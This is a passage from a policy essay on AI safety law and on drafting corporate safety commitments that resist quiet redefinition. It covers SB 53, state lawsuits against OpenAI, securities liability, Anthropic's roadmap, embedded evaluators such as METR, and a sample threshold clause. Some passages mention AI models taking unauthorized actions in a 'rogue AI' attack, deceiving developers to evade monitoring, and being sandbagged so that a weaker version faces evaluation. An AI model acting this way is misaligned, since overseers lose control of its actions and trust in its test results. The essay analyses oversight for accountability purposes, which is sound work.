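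Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

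OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, a month after the attack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). After the state sued, a company spokesperson said that Bonta "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and promised to keep working with the state (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The complaint of unfair treatment has some merit, since Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorized actions that summer, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions. The state still has to prove that claim, which rests partly on an investigation that the state says OpenAI obstructed (Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*).

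When OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025, California's attorney general negotiated concessions from the company, including a promise to prioritize safety (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). A company can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes, but it would presumably need the state's consent to change terms it had negotiated with the state. States rarely get this opportunity, however, because most AI companies can reorganize without an attorney general's cooperation.

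### What companies tell customers and investors

Consumer protection law can cover promises that aren't in any safety framework. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, partly under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, including four for deceptive or unfair practices and one for fraudulent misrepresentation. The state also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

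Florida's evidence includes OpenAI's 2023 pledge on computing power. According to The Decoder, the state alleges that the company put only 1 to 2 percent of its computing power toward safety instead of the promised 20 percent. That comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because the pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If capacity doubled every year, roughly 3 to 5 percent of the total over the pledge's four years would have been enough, so 1 to 2 percent would still fall short, but by much less. A court that considers the claim may have to decide what the pledge meant, which OpenAI has so far been free to reinterpret.

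Such cases usually depend on what an ordinary customer would have understood, so a company's private reading of its own words is less useful as a defense. False descriptions of current practice are the easiest to prove, because a claim like "we monitor every test" is true or false when the company makes it, whereas a company that breaks a promise may have sincerely intended to keep it. Even a successful case may do little for earlier customers. California's action over Tesla's product names changed the company's advertising but got no refunds for people who had already paid.

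Companies have to be more careful with what they tell investors, especially when they first sell shares to the public. For that sale, they must file a registration statement, whose main part is the prospectus. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement contained a materially false statement or was misleading because it omitted a material fact. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks that managed the sale can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care.

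Investors who sue over a blog post or a safety policy have a harder task, because they generally have to use the broader rule against securities fraud and prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Courts also tend to treat general statements of good intentions as too vague for investors to rely on. Congress gave companies some protection for forecasts that turn out to be wrong, but not for forecasts made in initial public offerings. The same statement about safety can therefore expose a company to more legal risk in a prospectus than on a policy page.

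The sums involved are also much larger. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. If a false statement about safety in the prospectus caused those shares to fall 10 percent, buyers could lose up to $8.1 billion, or 8,100 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. This probably helps explain why Anthropic revised its prospectus twice in 15 days as its view of its AI research threshold changed.

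Securities law protects people who buy shares, and protects the public only indirectly. If a company admits in its prospectus that its safeguards are weak, investors who buy anyway have little basis for a claim on that ground. Describing a safety policy accurately in a prospectus also does not oblige the company to keep the policy afterwards.

### Stricter law and its costs

The obvious way to close the gap in SB 53 is to let someone outside the company decide what is safe enough. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued for this. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports his view that transparency laws are not enough and that the release of unsafe models "should be blocked or reversed". In a proposal from the same month, Anthropic (2026) called for developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks and answer to an agency that could act on the results.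 In November, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development.

A government test does not solve the problem unless failing it has consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework with mandatory pre-release evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI were understaffed, the requirement would only delay releases. The institute also warned that whether anyone could enforce the proposal would depend on terms it left undefined.

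Critics of stricter law argue that today's definitions will not fit future models. Lawfare makes this point about many state and federal bills, and adds that regulation should burden small companies less. SB 53 largely spares small companies because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Keeping its definitions current is harder. The law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is easy to apply, but better algorithms could let a developer build a dangerous model with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend any needed updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would still have to adopt them.

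SB 53 lets companies set their own capability thresholds, which keeps that part of the law flexible but also allows them to weaken their rules. A regulator that fixed the score in the virus test at 40 percent could prevent an opportunistic change, but it could also force companies to keep using a test that everybody knew was bad.

Disclosure also has drawbacks, including the possible loss of trade secrets. xAI sued California over a separate law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). In March 2026 a judge refused to block that law while the case continued, criticizing xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The trade-secret argument would be weaker against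 SB 53, which lets companies redact secrets if they describe what they removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

A less familiar objection is that making promises enforceable may discourage companies from making them. Under SB 53, a company that promises numerical limits takes on more legal risk than one with the same safeguards that promises only to use good judgment, because missing a limit by a single percentage point would break its framework, while a promise of good judgment is very hard to break. In June 2026, xAI removed the numbers from its rules for accepting a risk, though there is no evidence that the law was the reason. A legal minimum for what frameworks must contain would reduce this incentive to be vague.

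### Federal bills and the states

Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Bonta wrote to congressional leaders to oppose it, and lawmakers rejected it that July, according to the California Attorney General's Office. Bonta has since warned against giving Congress exclusive authority over AI, citing its past gridlock on the subject, and has been building AI expertise within the office (The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026)).

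Barmann reported that a comprehensive federal AI bill was still pending in Congress as of mid-November 2026, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. That month, Representative Lori Trahan released an updated version of another proposal, the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that it sets a federal floor and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself.

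A floor is a national minimum that states may exceed, while a ceiling prevents them from requiring more. If Congress copied SB 53 as a ceiling, companies would save money by following one set of rules, but Illinois could lose its audits before the first one took place. A floor would let California go ahead with the proposals it announced in November, which include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories.

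The federal government has also encouraged self-regulation. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported in October that companies were starting to adopt a voluntary safety framework that President Trump had laid out. The article also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. Even without a new AI law, the commission could treat a false claim about following such a framework as deception.

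## How to write a commitment that is hard to redefine quietly

A company that publishes a safety commitment wants people to believe it but also wants to be able to correct it later. These aims conflict because the freedom to correct mistakes also lets the company drop duties that have become burdensome. Careful drafting can't stop a company from changing its own policy, but it can make it much harder to do so quietly. Anthropic already follows some of this section's advice for its list of safety goals, although it grades the goals itself.

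### Promises that stop being worth keeping

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the underlying problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defenses there. If people build anyway, the government's best choice is to protect the houses, and people who foresee this will build. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, meaning that the government has good reason to make the promise today but will later have good reason to break it, even though its aims have not changed.

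A promise to pause AI training works in much the same way. The company gains trust as soon as it makes the promise and pays nothing until a model crosses the threshold. Suppose that keeping the promise would then cost *C*, that getting caught in a quiet change would cost *P* in lost trust, and that outsiders would notice the change with probability *q*. A company that weighed only these costs would keep its promise if

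*C* < *q* × *P*.

If *C* is 30, *P* is 100 and *q* is 0.2, the quiet change has an expected cost of 20, which is less than *C*, so the company makes the change. If better drafting raises *q* to 0.9, the expected cost rises to 90 and the company keeps its promise. If *C* is 120, better drafting can't make the company keep its promise, but the company still has a reason to announce the change if announcing it costs less than being exposed.

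Fixing the wording of a commitment does not stop a company from distorting the measurement it relies on. Campbell's law, proposed by the social scientist Donald Campbell in the 1970s, is that the more people use a measure to make decisions, the more pressure they feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it was meant to track. If a test score can delay a release, staff may stop looking hard for a dangerous ability, or train the model in a way that lowers the score without making the model safer.

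The argument for flexibility is also strong. Anthropic's first policy promised a sixfold testing buffer that the company later found it could not measure. After reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its own compliance. Holding a company to a meaningless number makes nobody safer, and a company that can never correct its promises will probably make vague ones. A sensible compromise is to let the company change any rule but restrict how it does so.

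### What each drafting method prevents

The easiest method is to keep every dated version online and mark what changed between them. A company's own summary can omit an awkward deletion, as OpenAI's change log omitted the end of outside audits, but a mechanical comparison shows every change. The comparison is much less useful after a complete rewrite, because nearly every line is marked and readers can't tell whether a duty was moved or removed. A list of all the old duties, with the new location of each or the word "dropped", would work better. Neither method helps when a company reinterprets wording it hasn't changed.

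Advance notice gives staff, reviewers and regulators time to object while the old rule still applies, though the company can ignore every objection. California's SB 53 instead lets a company publish a change up to 30 days after making it. A notice period shouldn't delay improvements, but if stricter rules were exempt, companies would describe every change as stricter. The simplest solution is for both the old and new texts to apply during the notice period. Stricter rules then take effect at once, looser ones have to wait, and nobody has to decide which kind a change is.

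A ban on changes while a model is under test would stop a company from seeing a score and then moving the threshold. Trial registries have a similar purpose. Taken literally, the ban would almost never allow a change, because a large developer almost always has some model under test. A more practical rule would be to judge each model by the version of the policy in force when its main training run began. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic assessed its models as of a date one week after its July 2026 threshold took effect, so under this rule it would have had to apply an earlier wording to them. But a company can often guess the next model's score from the last one's, and change the threshold before training starts.

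Publishing a verdict under both the old and the new wording is probably the most informative method, as it was for the hunger targets. This takes little extra work when the same test results can be used for both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists near the start the changes to the policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. It helps to have the changes in the same document as the assessment, but the list doesn't show what the verdict would have been under the old wording. The method fails if the company has stopped running the old test, or never defined the old standard, as with Anthropic's ASL-4.

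Having an outside judge decide whether a threshold has been met takes the decision away from the people an unfavorable one would hurt. This matters most for thresholds written in words, since anyone with the right instruments can check a numerical threshold such as the energy ratio for fusion ignition. Appointing a judge still leaves open who chooses and pays the judge, how much the judge can see, and whether the company can end the arrangement.

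Finally, fixing the consequence in advance prevents a company from admitting that a model has crossed a threshold and then deciding that little needs to happen. But a drastic consequence raises *C*, which makes the company more tempted not to find a crossing. A modest, automatic one, such as no wider use of the model until an outsider has checked the safeguards, may achieve more than a pause that nobody expects the company to carry out. The consequence should also apply when it is unclear whether the model has crossed the threshold, because otherwise the company would benefit from not finding out.

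### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced with version 3.0 of its policy, is the best working example of open revision in AI safety. The roadmap is a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, nearly all with target dates. Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes, which had 12 entries by 19 October 2026, one of which corrected a mistyped deadline. It keeps the earlier wordings in *Previous goals*, an archive of goals it has completed or significantly modified.

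| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two started; logged as complete on 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Inventory and early cost analysis for a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then marked complete |
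| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
| Keep training in line with Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Automated search for ways around safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic handled the postponement in the third row well. Ten days before the deadline, it published the new date and explained that it had moved people to broader security work, which it expected to be more valuable. It also admitted it had become skeptical of isolated computer networks as a near-term option. Readers can find the old text, the new text and the reason together.

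Anthropic was less clear when it closed that goal. The project was supposed to include physical security controls, but the company disclosed in October that it had not focused on them. It wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" and marked the goal complete. Only an inventory and a preliminary analysis had a deadline, so the label is defensible, but a stricter grader might have written "partly complete".

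The Constitution goal is a better example of generous grading. Anthropic had promised to test its alignment arguments thoroughly, partly by checking whether its methods could catch models it had deliberately trained to misbehave. It did some of this, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It also stopped routinely running a promised check of its training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, which is a sensible reason. But the shortfall in testing was a miss, and Anthropic called the goal "retired", as no goal in the archive has the status "missed".

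In July, Anthropic had also "clarified" its deadline for updating the public Constitution. The original deadline was 90 days after a relevant internal update, and the new one is 90 days after the company deploys a model trained on the updated text. If Anthropic changed the internal text on 1 January and deployed the model on 1 June, the deadline would move from 1 April to 30 August. "Clarified" understates the change, but the archive has both wordings, so readers can compare them.

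Anthropic names no outside grader for any of these goals. Its full-time employees, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the unredacted roadmap, so many people could notice a false claim. The automated search has the strongest evidence of success. Anthropic compared it with outside hackers on eight questions for each of three generations of its biological weapons filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. This result is specific and impressive, but Anthropic designed the comparison and has not yet published the details.

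Anthropic's public goals are also not binding. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic calls them public goals to distinguish them from commitments, when its commitments are hardly binding either. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't achieve it, and according to Williams and Freund it accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company. One of the newest goals would be very hard to fail, because Anthropic can meet it by publishing, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to publish one.

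### Evaluators inside the company

In autumn 2026 Anthropic began giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. It announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture in September and an arrangement with METR in October. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see the unpublished evidence and publish their conclusions.

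This kind of access matters because many commitments concern what happens inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the point is hard to dispute.

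Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, but it decides which material falls into those categories.

More access seems to lead to more redaction. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. When METR saw far more material for the November assessment of AI research, Anthropic also redacted far more. METR could at least disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa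 adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

An evaluator can also review the redactions. METR (2026) did this when it examined Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It read the full text and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with the stated reasons. Readers still couldn't see the redacted evidence, but they could learn whether an outsider thought Anthropic had good reasons for withholding it.

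Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objecting that METR has only about 35 employees, accepts free use of AI models from the companies it assesses, and has staff with close social ties to those companies, as METR discloses. Gyges also argues that Anthropic can end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiner. The charge of dependence is hard to reconcile with METR's public criticism of two of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Staffing may also improve, as METR's *Updates* mentions about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. But Gyges is right that Anthropic can end the arrangement. METR can publish its view, but it can't stop a release or insist on staying.

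Money may be a bigger problem with other evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to have no financial stake in the company they assess, yet its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, and that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

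### Trackers and ratings

Outside groups check companies' promises in several ways, and each method finds different problems. METR's December 2025 comparison of safety policies covers what twelve companies had put in writing, so it is useful for spotting a missing element but provides little evidence of compliance. The Midas Project compares a company's conduct with its written commitments, which is how it caught xAI's missed deadline in 2025 and came to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own framework in 2026.

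The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, surveys AI companies and grades them in its safety index. For the winter 2025 edition, it asked companies to describe their current practices, kept the previous edition's questions so that it could compare results over time, and planned to publish all the answers after grading. Fixed questions prevent the rating from drifting, and published answers give outsiders a dated baseline that a company can't later edit. However, the companies supply the answers, and the overall grade can stay the same even if a company drops one important promise.

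Testing a safeguard directly is slower than checking a company's documents but reveals more, because a company with a flawed monitoring system could pass any document check. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported similar results from a three-week exercise at OpenAI that it ran with a Redwood Research employee.

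### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration, not any company's policy. It combines the methods above and applies them to a test of laboratory work with viruses.

> 1. A model crosses the threshold unless the evaluator can show with 95 percent confidence that the model's true score on Test V is below 40 percent.
> 2. The version of this clause in force when a model's main training run began applies to that model permanently.
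> 3. The company will publish any change, with the changed text marked and the reasons given, 60 days before it takes effect. Until then, both versions apply.
> 4. For a year after a change, the evaluator will publish every verdict under both versions.
> 5. The evaluator has a two-year contract that the company cannot end early. The evaluator will disclose any redaction that affects a verdict.
> 6. If a model crosses the threshold, the company will not release it or expand its internal use until the evaluator confirms that the safeguards in Annex A work.

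Under the first paragraph, uncertainty counts against the company. Suppose the test has 200 questions and a model answers 35 percent correctly. The standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 200), or about 3.4 percentage points, so the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is 35 + 1.645 × 3.4, or about 40.5 percent, and the model counts as having crossed the threshold. With 400 questions, the same score would give an upper limit of about 38.9 percent and the model would pass, so a company with a safe model has a reason to want a more precise test.

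The clause would also block the last-minute loosening that SB 53 allows, because the 40 percent limit would still apply to a model already in training.

A determined company could still evade this commitment. It could remove from the training data only the topics that Test V covers, leaving the model just as dangerous on related ones. It could give the evaluator a version that performs worse than the one it plans to sell. If it expected its next model to fail, it could announce a looser threshold 60 days before training began and still comply with every paragraph. It could also fill Annex A with weak safeguards, which the evaluator would have to approve if they worked as described.

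The company could also repeal the clause. Models already in training would formally stay covered, but a company willing to repeal the clause might well repeal the second paragraph too, and only a contract or a law could stop it. The evaluator could sue over its own contract, but the public could not. The company would still have to announce the repeal 60 days ahead and mark the deleted text.
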